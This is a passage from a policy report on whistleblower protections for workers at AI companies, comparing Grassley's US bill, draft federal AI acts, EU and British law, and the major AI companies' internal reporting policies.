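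The bill applies to any business that pays the whistleblower, so it covers far more than the frontier developers that California's SB 53 regulates. It defines AI very broadly, mentioning robots and excluding only common products that contain AI, such as word processors and map software. Under the bill, a nurse could report that her hospital kept using an AI system that recommended dangerous doses.

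Under the bill, current and former employees and independent contractors could take their concerns to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also tell a supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The bill does not say that the regulator or law enforcement agency must be federal, so a San Francisco researcher who answered the New York attorney general's appeal to AI workers would have a good argument for protection.

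The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators. Someone who gave an AI company's documents to the SEC, Congress and a newspaper, as Frances Haugen did with Facebook's, could claim protection for going to the SEC and Congress but not for going to the newspaper.

### What a dismissed employee could do

The bill would bar employers from firing, demoting, suspending, threatening, harassing or blacklisting someone for a protected report. It would also forbid retaliation after the person leaves the job, which matters in a field with so few employers.

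An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. The bill uses the procedure and burdens of proof from a 2000 federal law for airline workers. That law gives employees only 90 days to complain and holds employers to the same "clear and convincing" standard of proof as SB 53.

If the Labor Department did not reach a final decision within 180 days, and the employee had not delayed it in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. She would have to sue within six years of the retaliation and within three years of learning the relevant facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. These generous limits would not help someone who missed the 90-day deadline for complaining to the department, because she could sue only after filing that complaint.

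An employee who wins would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. Suppose she earns $300,000 a year and spends 18 months out of work. Her lost pay is $450,000, so the company would owe her $900,000 before interest and other damages.

No contract or company policy could waive these rights, and no employer could force an employee into arbitration before she used them. OpenAI's 2024 exit papers required departing staff to give up their existing whistleblowing claims and take disputes to private arbitration. Under the bill, neither term could have blocked a retaliation claim. But the ban covers only rights that the bill creates, which do not include public criticism, so a non-disparagement clause like the one Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign would still be lawful.

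### From a Senate committee to the defence bill

The Senate sent Grassley's bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. California Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a matching bill in the House. Later in 2025, 22 groups wrote to the Senate committee's chairman in support. They argued that past insiders had often revealed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

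Bullock and Arnold thought in June 2025 that the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. It had support from both parties and almost no open opposition. Yet by 21 May 2026 its only recorded actions were its introduction and referral to the committee, both on the same day, according to Bill Sponsor's *A bill to prohibit employment discrimination against whistleblowers reporting AI security* (2025).

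In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill on military policy and spending. Congress treats that bill as one it must pass, so Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote.

They also credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors. But the 2025 bill already covers current and former independent contractors, so any change was probably small.

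The committee version of the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 15 June. For an amendment to become law with the bill, the Senate has to adopt it, and negotiators from both chambers then have to keep it in the final text. It is unclear whether the latest version of the bill includes the whistleblower protections.

The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, which the House passed in July 2026, is separate from the amendment. It would strengthen protection for people who work for federal contractors of every kind, according to the House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia and Chairman James Comer Pass Bipartisan Bill* (2026). The bill is not about AI, but it might help staff at an AI company with a government contract.

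### A weaker rival, and three bills in progress

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would make large frontier developers publish and follow safety frameworks, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits. Section 113 would protect whistleblowers, with much the same remedies as Grassley's bill. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, an employee who wins her case would get her job back, double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs.

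The draft Great American AI Act would protect a researcher only if she reported a breach of the federal rules on building, releasing or running AI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law, although Obernolte's own House bill had covered them a year earlier.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls this a serious defect and argues that the section adds little, because state laws, including California's, already protect people who report law-breaking. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) promised to raise the leading state whistleblower laws to a national standard. The draft does not do that, because it leaves out reports of dangers that break no law. New York already protects those reports, and California protects some of them.

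Bullock is right about the gap but slightly undervalues the section. The draft would also create new federal duties, so an employee in any state could safely report that her company had broken its own safety framework. However, those duties would expire after three years, leaving fewer violations for her to report.

Bullock writes that Trahan's office had signalled a willingness to fix the draft's whistleblower section. On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The summary site PolicyRisk (2026) reports that the act would give people a confidential way to report critical safety incidents to a federal official. A worried employee would then have somewhere to report, but confidentiality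 would not save her job if her employer identified her. It is not clear whether the act, or the revised version current in December, kept the draft's ban on retaliation or extended it to cover reports of dangers that break no law.

It is also unclear whether two other proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would protect whistleblowers. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and let the government stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), does not mention whistleblowers, but it may not cover every section, and the sponsors were still asking experts for comments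 on the text.

Whistleblower protection could easily drop out of a compromise. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders about federal AI law (ARI, 2026). The groups cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason to act, but their minimum demands were binding safety standards, independent audits and freedom for states to go further. They listed whistleblower protection among other measures that deserved attention. Several of the groups had signed the 2025 letter supporting Grassley's bill.

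### What supporters would still change

Sayidali and colleagues call Grassley's bill the strongest proposal and still find three gaps in it.

The bill would let a whistleblower defeat a silence agreement in court, but it would not punish a company for writing one. An employee who has not yet spoken may not know that the agreement is unenforceable. A March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found that sweeping agreements discourage reports for this reason. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 makes the agreement itself an offence, and the agency brought a record number of cases under it in the 2024 fiscal year, including one with an $18 million penalty. Congress could copy that rule, though it would need to choose an agency to enforce it.

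The bill also covers only people paid by a company. Academics and volunteers often test models for dangerous behaviour, and the company can cut off their access when they find something embarrassing. Reinstatement and back pay would do little for them because they have no job to lose. They would need a right to keep their access, but a company would still need to be able to revoke it from someone who had actually abused it. A rule that does both is harder to draft than Sayidali and colleagues suggest.

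The treatment of equity is the simplest gap to close. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity, more than twice the doubled back pay in the example of the researcher out of work for 18 months. A court might treat the loss of shares as retaliation, or might decide that shares in a private company are too speculative to value. One sentence in the law naming the cancellation of equity as retaliation would resolve most of this uncertainty. It should also cover exclusion from the company's share sales, which OpenAI threatened in 2024.

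Grassley's bill offers no reward either. The SEC had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers by mid-2025, an average of about $5 million each, Bullock and Arnold report. In a study of corporate fraud, Dyck and colleagues found that rewards seemed to matter more than bans on retaliation. But the SEC pays its rewards from the penalties it collects. A warning about a danger that breaks no law may produce no penalty, so Congress would have to find the money elsewhere.

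### The objections

Sayidali and colleagues say that federal employees have been protected for decades when they report a "substantial and specific" danger, and that courts have not required a catastrophe. This is their reply to a complaint company lawyers could make, that the meaning of that phrase and of an "appropriate" response is unclear. Bullock and Arnold note that railway workers are also protected when they report "hazardous safety or security conditions".

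"Appropriately" is vaguer. The engineer worried about her driverless train would think it appropriate to stop the service, and her managers would not. But the bill would only bar the managers from punishing her for telling a regulator, and would not require them to stop the service. A vague standard does much less damage in a law like this than in one that tells companies how to build their products.

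Trade secrets are a more serious worry, because the evidence of a danger may be the design of an unreleased model. The bill limits the risk by protecting only reports made inside the company or to public officials. But those officials include all 535 voting members of Congress, and the Constitution lets a member read a secret document aloud in debate without being sued.

The bill also protects only a "lawful act". The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity only for reports of suspected law-breaking. If an employee handed over model designs to report a danger that breaks no law, the company could therefore argue that she had acted unlawfully and lost her protection. She would be safer describing the danger and letting investigators request the files. It would be better for Congress to extend the 2016 immunity to the dangers the bill covers.

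Employees could also misuse the law in ordinary disputes. Someone who expects to lose her job for poor work might send a regulator a safety complaint first, and then call her dismissal retaliation. She would still need a reasonable belief in the danger, and the company could win by proving it would have dismissed her anyway. Under the airline rules, the Labor Department can make someone who files a frivolous complaint pay up to $1,000 towards the employer's legal fees.

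These safeguards won't stop every bad claim. A company that had good reasons to dismiss someone but kept poor records might fail to meet the high standard of proof, and a $1,000 fee would not deter many people hoping for double back pay. But the standard is high because employers hold most of the evidence and can accuse almost anyone of poor performance, as Figure AI did with Robert Gruendel. Companies can protect themselves by recording performance problems when they happen.

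The last objection is that a federal law might override stronger state laws. Grassley's bill has no clause overriding state law, but the Great American AI Act draft would, for three years, override state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. It would not override laws of general application, so New York's Section 740 and California's Section 1102.5, which protect workers in every industry, should survive.

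SB 53 is at greater risk, and Bullock expects the draft to override it. SB 53's whistleblower section might survive because it governs how developers treat their staff rather than how they build models, but it applies only to frontier developers, so a court could rule either way. If that section were overridden, a safety researcher in California who warned of a catastrophic risk that broke no law would lose the protection she has had since January 2026, and the draft would not replace it.

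Some defenders of the draft say it would override only the few state laws on frontier AI and replace them with stronger federal rules. Bullock would generally welcome that trade, but he thinks courts would read the clause more broadly. Even if courts read it narrowly, the trade would be bad for whistleblowers unless the new version protects reports of dangers that break no law. The SAFE AI Act would avoid this problem by letting states adopt stronger rules.

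### The $200 million danger again

Grassley's bill would protect the California employee who believes that a new model could break into a city's water system and cause $200 million in damage. State law doesn't protect her because the damage is too small. The bill sets no minimum amount of damage, and Bullock and Arnold say it should cover, for example, a cyberattack that cripples infrastructure but does only tens of millions of dollars in damage. The contractor who tested the model with her would have the same rights.

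Both could report the danger to a manager, a regulator or a member of Congress if they reasonably believed that the company was failing to deal with it. They would have a strong case if the company released the model without fixing the problem, but a much weaker one if it had already postponed the release and was working on a repair. If the only danger was that the model could steal $200 million from banks, they would have to argue that the theft threatened public safety or national security, which seems difficult unless it could disrupt the banking system.

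The Great American AI Act draft would protect neither the employee nor the contractor, because the company has broken no federal law. If the company were a large frontier developer and had broken its own published framework by releasing the model, they would be protected, because they could report the release as a violation of the draft's federal rules.

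## What do European law, British law and the companies' own rules offer?

A tester in Paris who thinks a new AI model could break into a city's water system has two rights she would not have in California or New York. She can take her warning to a newspaper in some circumstances, and if her employer dismisses her, she does not have to show that the warning played any part in the decision. But EU law protects her only if she is reporting a breach of EU law, a limit that British law does not have. Company policies cover some of what the laws leave out, though a court may not enforce them.

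### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum rules that every member state must write into its own law. It protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, former staff and job applicants. It also protects "facilitators", who help someone report, and colleagues or relatives who could face retaliation.

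The Directive covers breaches at other organisations that a person deals with at work, so an outside evaluator's employee who finds a breach while testing a company's model can report it. It forbids many forms of retaliation, including blacklisting and cancelling a contract for services, and these bans could matter more to an evaluator than rules about dismissal.

The Directive covers breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as product safety, transport safety and privacy. Breaches include conduct that is not strictly illegal but defeats the purpose of the rules. An employee can also report a breach that is very likely to happen. But the Directive does not cover a danger that no EU rule addresses, and it does not affect national rules on classified information, so it would not have helped someone in Edward Snowden's position.

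An employee can choose between two routes:

1. **Internal.** Companies with at least 50 workers must have a confidential reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of that.
2. **External.** She can go straight to a designated public authority without telling her employer first. It normally has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.

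She can go public if she has already reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time. She can also go public at once if she reasonably believes that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that an authority would be unlikely to deal with it, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence.

If she reports a dangerous model to an authority on 1 March, she may have to wait until June or even September before she can safely talk to a journalist, and by then the company may have released the model. To speak sooner, she would have to rely on the exception for imminent danger, and a court might later disagree that the danger was imminent.

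Her employer cannot sue her for revealing trade secrets if she meets the conditions and had reasonable grounds to think that revealing them was necessary to expose the breach. This goes further than the American Defend Trade Secrets Act, which covers only confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers. But she remains liable if she committed a separate crime to get the material, such as hacking into a colleague's account. No contract, including an arbitration agreement, can waive her rights.

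The Directive's rule on proof may help her most. She only has to show that she made a protected report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". Under California's SB 53, she would first have to show that the report probably contributed to the harm. If OpenAI had dismissed its three safety researchers in Paris after they had made protected reports, it would have had to show the court what they had done wrong.

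As under Grassley's bill, an employee who expects to lose her job could exploit this rule by reporting something first. She would still need reasonable grounds for the report, and member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information.

### The AI Act and the AI Office

Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, applies the Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the act. The article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, took effect on 2 August 2026. Before then, someone who reported a breach of the act had protection only if the conduct also broke another law that the Directive covered, such as privacy rules.

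The EU amended the AI Act shortly before that date. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up the changes made by the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. These changes do not appear to have moved the date for whistleblowers, but they postponed many duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Until those duties apply, employees will find it hard to report breaches of them.

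The guide at artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some member states may be slow to extend their whistleblower laws to the AI Act, and that some have not properly implemented the Directive. Employees should therefore check their own country's law before relying on Article 87.

The duties that matter most at the leading AI companies concern general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Companies whose models pose "systemic risks" must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A memo like Leopold Aschenbrenner's, about weak defences against spies, could describe a breach of the cybersecurity duty. The Paris tester could report that her company had released its model without dealing with the danger to water systems. She would have to argue that the risk was systemic, which seems plausible if the model could attack many cities. If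 the company had postponed the release to fix the problem, she would probably have no breach to report.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, opened a whistleblower channel on 24 November 2025 (Agence Europe, *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems*, 2025). It is open to people with a professional connection to an AI provider, including employees, contractors, shareholders and managers (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026). They can write in any official EU language and remain anonymous. Under the Directive, people who report to an EU body get the same protection as those who report to a national authority.

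The AI Office can act only on matters it supervises. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* points out that national authorities handle many other AI systems, so an employee may have to work out which office is responsible. The Directive makes a wrong choice less risky, because a national authority that receives a report meant for another must pass it on securely.

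A researcher in San Francisco could also use the AI Office's reporting channel if her company offered its model in Europe. But if the company fired her, she would probably have to rely on American law, which mostly does not list the AI Office among the bodies to which workers can report and be protected. The Commission does not appear to have published how many reports the AI Office has received or what it did about them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the channel works.

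### Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act

Britain left the EU before the deadline for adopting the Directive and still relies on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. British law matters for AI because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and several American companies have offices there.

The act protects a worker who discloses information that she reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing, including that somebody's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The company need not have broken any law, and the act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. A British tester who warned her manager about the water system would therefore have a good claim to protection.

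The word "likely" could be a problem for whistleblowers, because an appeal tribunal read it as "more probable than not" in a 2003 case about breaches of legal duties. An engineer who thinks her driverless train has a 2% chance each year of a serious collision could not meet that test. She could argue instead that passengers are already in danger every time they board. That seems the better reading for safety cases, but a researcher worried about an unreleased model would find the argument harder to make.

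The conditions become stricter as the worker moves further from her employer:

| Whom she tells | What she needs, besides the basic test |
|---|---|
| Her employer | Nothing more |
| A lawyer, to get advice | Nothing more |
| An approved outside body | A reasonable belief that the allegation is substantially true and that the body deals with such matters |
| A journalist or anyone else | Usually the same belief in its truth, no aim of personal gain, a good reason for not relying on the other routes, and a disclosure that is reasonable in all the circumstances |

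The conditions for telling a journalist are looser if the problem is exceptionally serious. The act covers employees, agency staff and many contractors, but not volunteers or people who are genuinely in business for themselves. It sets no minimum length of service and no upper limit on compensation. However, a dismissed worker who wants a tribunal to continue her pay until the hearing must apply within seven days.

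The government keeps the list of approved bodies, which the law calls "prescribed persons". None of them specialises in the dangers of advanced AI. The Information Commissioner deals with personal data and Ofcom with online safety. The Health and Safety Executive is probably the closest match for the water system, because its remit includes dangers to the public from people's work, but it is better known for inspecting factories and building sites. Workers can also tell a member of Parliament about any matter that falls within another listed body's remit.

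The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has the expertise but does not appear to be on the list. Ministers could add it by order, without a new act of Parliament. This would be sensible, but the institute depends on companies to give it access voluntarily, and they might tell it less if their own staff could bring it complaints. It also cannot stop a release, so it would need to pass serious cases to a regulator that can.

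A company can fix part of this problem itself. Under the 1998 act, a worker who follows a procedure authorised by her employer gets the same protection as if she had told the employer, even if the procedure sends her to an outsider. The EU Directive also lets a third party run a company's internal reporting channel. An AI company could therefore name an outside evaluator in its procedure, and its British staff could report dangers to that evaluator with the same protection.

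The act also cancels any contract term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, so the clause that Google DeepMind's London staff protested against in November 2026 could not lawfully prevent such a report. But it could still deter someone who only wanted to call the company reckless, because an opinion that reveals no information is not a protected disclosure.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a Google DeepMind engineer has claimed before a British employment tribunal that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes this and denies firing him for his opinions. Someone relying on the 1998 act in such a case would have to show that he had disclosed information and not just objected to a policy.

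Campaigners and some members of Parliament want to create an Office of the Whistleblower, which would set standards, receive reports and help people who suffer retaliation. Others want to extend the act to more of the self-employed and to volunteers. Parliament has so far made narrower changes. The Employment Rights Act 2025 explicitly listed sexual harassment as a subject of protected disclosures and restricted agreements that silence workers about harassment and discrimination, but it made no similar changes for dangerous technology.

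### What the AI companies promise

A company can promise more than the law requires, but the promise may be hard to enforce. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns that American technology companies usually employ people "at will", which means a company can dismiss them for almost any reason the law does not forbid. A policy against retaliation does not necessarily change that. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argues that OpenAI's October firings show the danger of relying on companies to regulate themselves. Koch campaigns on this subject as the leader of AIWI, but he is right that a company policy is not equivalent to a legal right.

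The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, graded 29 features of each company's policy from 0 to 10. It used public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. The table combines its findings with the published policies and what is known about the companies' contracts.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
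|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Yes | Only the part on its safety framework | No, only a general code of conduct | No, only a summary and related documents | No |
| Can people report anonymously? | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes, through a hotline | Unclear |
| Are contractors covered? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Are former staff covered? | Explicitly only in the EU | Apparently | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
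| Are reports to outside AI safety bodies protected? | No | Yes | Yes | No | No evidence |
| Do non-disparagement terms remain? | Only by mutual agreement | Removed from standard severance terms | Yes, for existing London staff | Yes, in at least one former employee's contract | Unclear |
| Overall grade out of 10 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The differences between the top three grades are too small to mean much. For example, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI no points for letting investigators exchange messages with an anonymous reporter, although OpenAI's policy promises this. Full marks on that feature would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6. The institute also gave no points where it found no information, so xAI's very low grade mainly reflects how little the company has disclosed, although staff can't rely on protections they don't know about.

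OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, is the most detailed public document. Staff can raise concerns with a manager, the compliance team or an anonymous line, and can contact a regulator or Congress without telling the company. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two working days and normally to give an update within 30 days.

But OpenAI treats a safety concern differently from misconduct. If an employee reports that a colleague has stolen documents, an investigator gathers evidence and decides whether someone broke a rule. If she reports that a model is dangerous, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Under the policy, this is not a formal investigation. This approach is reasonable when experts disagree about a risk, but it would be less useful to someone who thinks the decision-makers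 are reckless. The team can refer her concern to a board committee, but she has no right to require this.

AIWI judged that OpenAI had fully or partly adopted eight of its 13 recommendations for improving an earlier version of the policy, but it still found no way to appeal and no promise of the monthly updates that SB 53 requires. The institute gave OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, while AIWI found none. AIWI seems to be right, because the policy mentions checks for conflicts of interest and possible referral to the board but sets out no separate channel.

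Anthropic's public policy is narrower, covering suspected breaches of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI notes that Anthropic handles other misconduct under unpublished policies. Evaluation organisations also seem able to use the channel to report problems to Anthropic. The institute gave Anthropic full marks on AI safety but none for protecting disclosures to the media.

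Google's grade depends heavily on what the company told the institute, because outsiders cannot read its full policy. Google got full marks for protecting responsible disclosures to the media and 9 out of 10 for stating that contracts cannot block safety reports. Five months later, its London staff were protesting about a clause that forbade criticism. The marks and the clause could be consistent, since a contract can allow safety reports and forbid other criticism. But an employee who has read only the contract may not know about the exception.

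Meta has a similar gap between its policy and its conduct. An emergency arbitration ruling bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, the former Facebook director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The institute's reviewers considered Meta's policy reasonable but thought enforcing non-disparagement agreements undermined it. Meta said it was developing a separate procedure for reporting catastrophic AI risks, with an anonymous option.

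These grades leave open how freely an employee may talk to an invited evaluator. OpenAI's policy protects reports to government bodies, which do not include METR. It lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" and "using non-approved communication channels" as examples of misconduct. These rules were in writing months before OpenAI fired the three researchers, whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. But the policy does not specify what an employee is authorised to tell an evaluator, which is the point in dispute. Anthropic and Google scored full marks for protecting reports to outside safety bodies, but that protection may not cover an informal conversation during an evaluation.

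### Where an insider can get help

A lawyer is usually the safest person to tell first, because the conversation is confidential and the order in which an employee tells people can determine whether the law protects her. The EU Directive requires member states to make free, independent advice available. In Britain, the charity Protect runs a free advice line. AIWI connects AI workers with specialist organisations and lawyers who work for free, and offers grants towards the workers' legal defence.

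AIWI advises people to see a lawyer before they raise a serious concern, even inside the company. It cites research that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal law. That figure does not show that internal reporting is riskier. Suppose 95 of every 100 whistleblowers report internally, five go only to a regulator, and a fifth of each group suffers retaliation. Internal reporters would account for 19 of the 20 cases, or 95%, even though both routes are equally risky. The advice is still good, because a lawyer can tell an employee whether her concern qualifies for legal protection and which recipients the law covers.

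A lawyer may not be able to judge whether the model is dangerous, so AIWI runs Third Opinion, a service that lets an insider anonymously question independent experts she helps choose. Her questions must not reveal confidential information. The train engineer, for example, could ask how to estimate the risk of a rare software fault without naming her company or sending its fault logs. This might save her from raising a false alarm or make her more confident in a real one. But the experts can judge only what she describes, and asking them does not count as reporting the danger to anyone who can stop it.

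Other services help people pass on evidence. Psst, an American nonprofit, lets technology workers deposit encrypted information and looks for others with similar concerns, so that nobody has to come forward alone. Many newspapers use SecureDrop, software that lets a source send files without revealing who or where they are. These tools protect the connection between source and recipient, but they cannot hide what is in the file. If only six people had access to a test report, or the company recorded who opened it, encryption will not keep the source anonymous for long. She should also avoid using a work computer or phone, even to look for a lawyer, because her employer may be able to see what she does on it.
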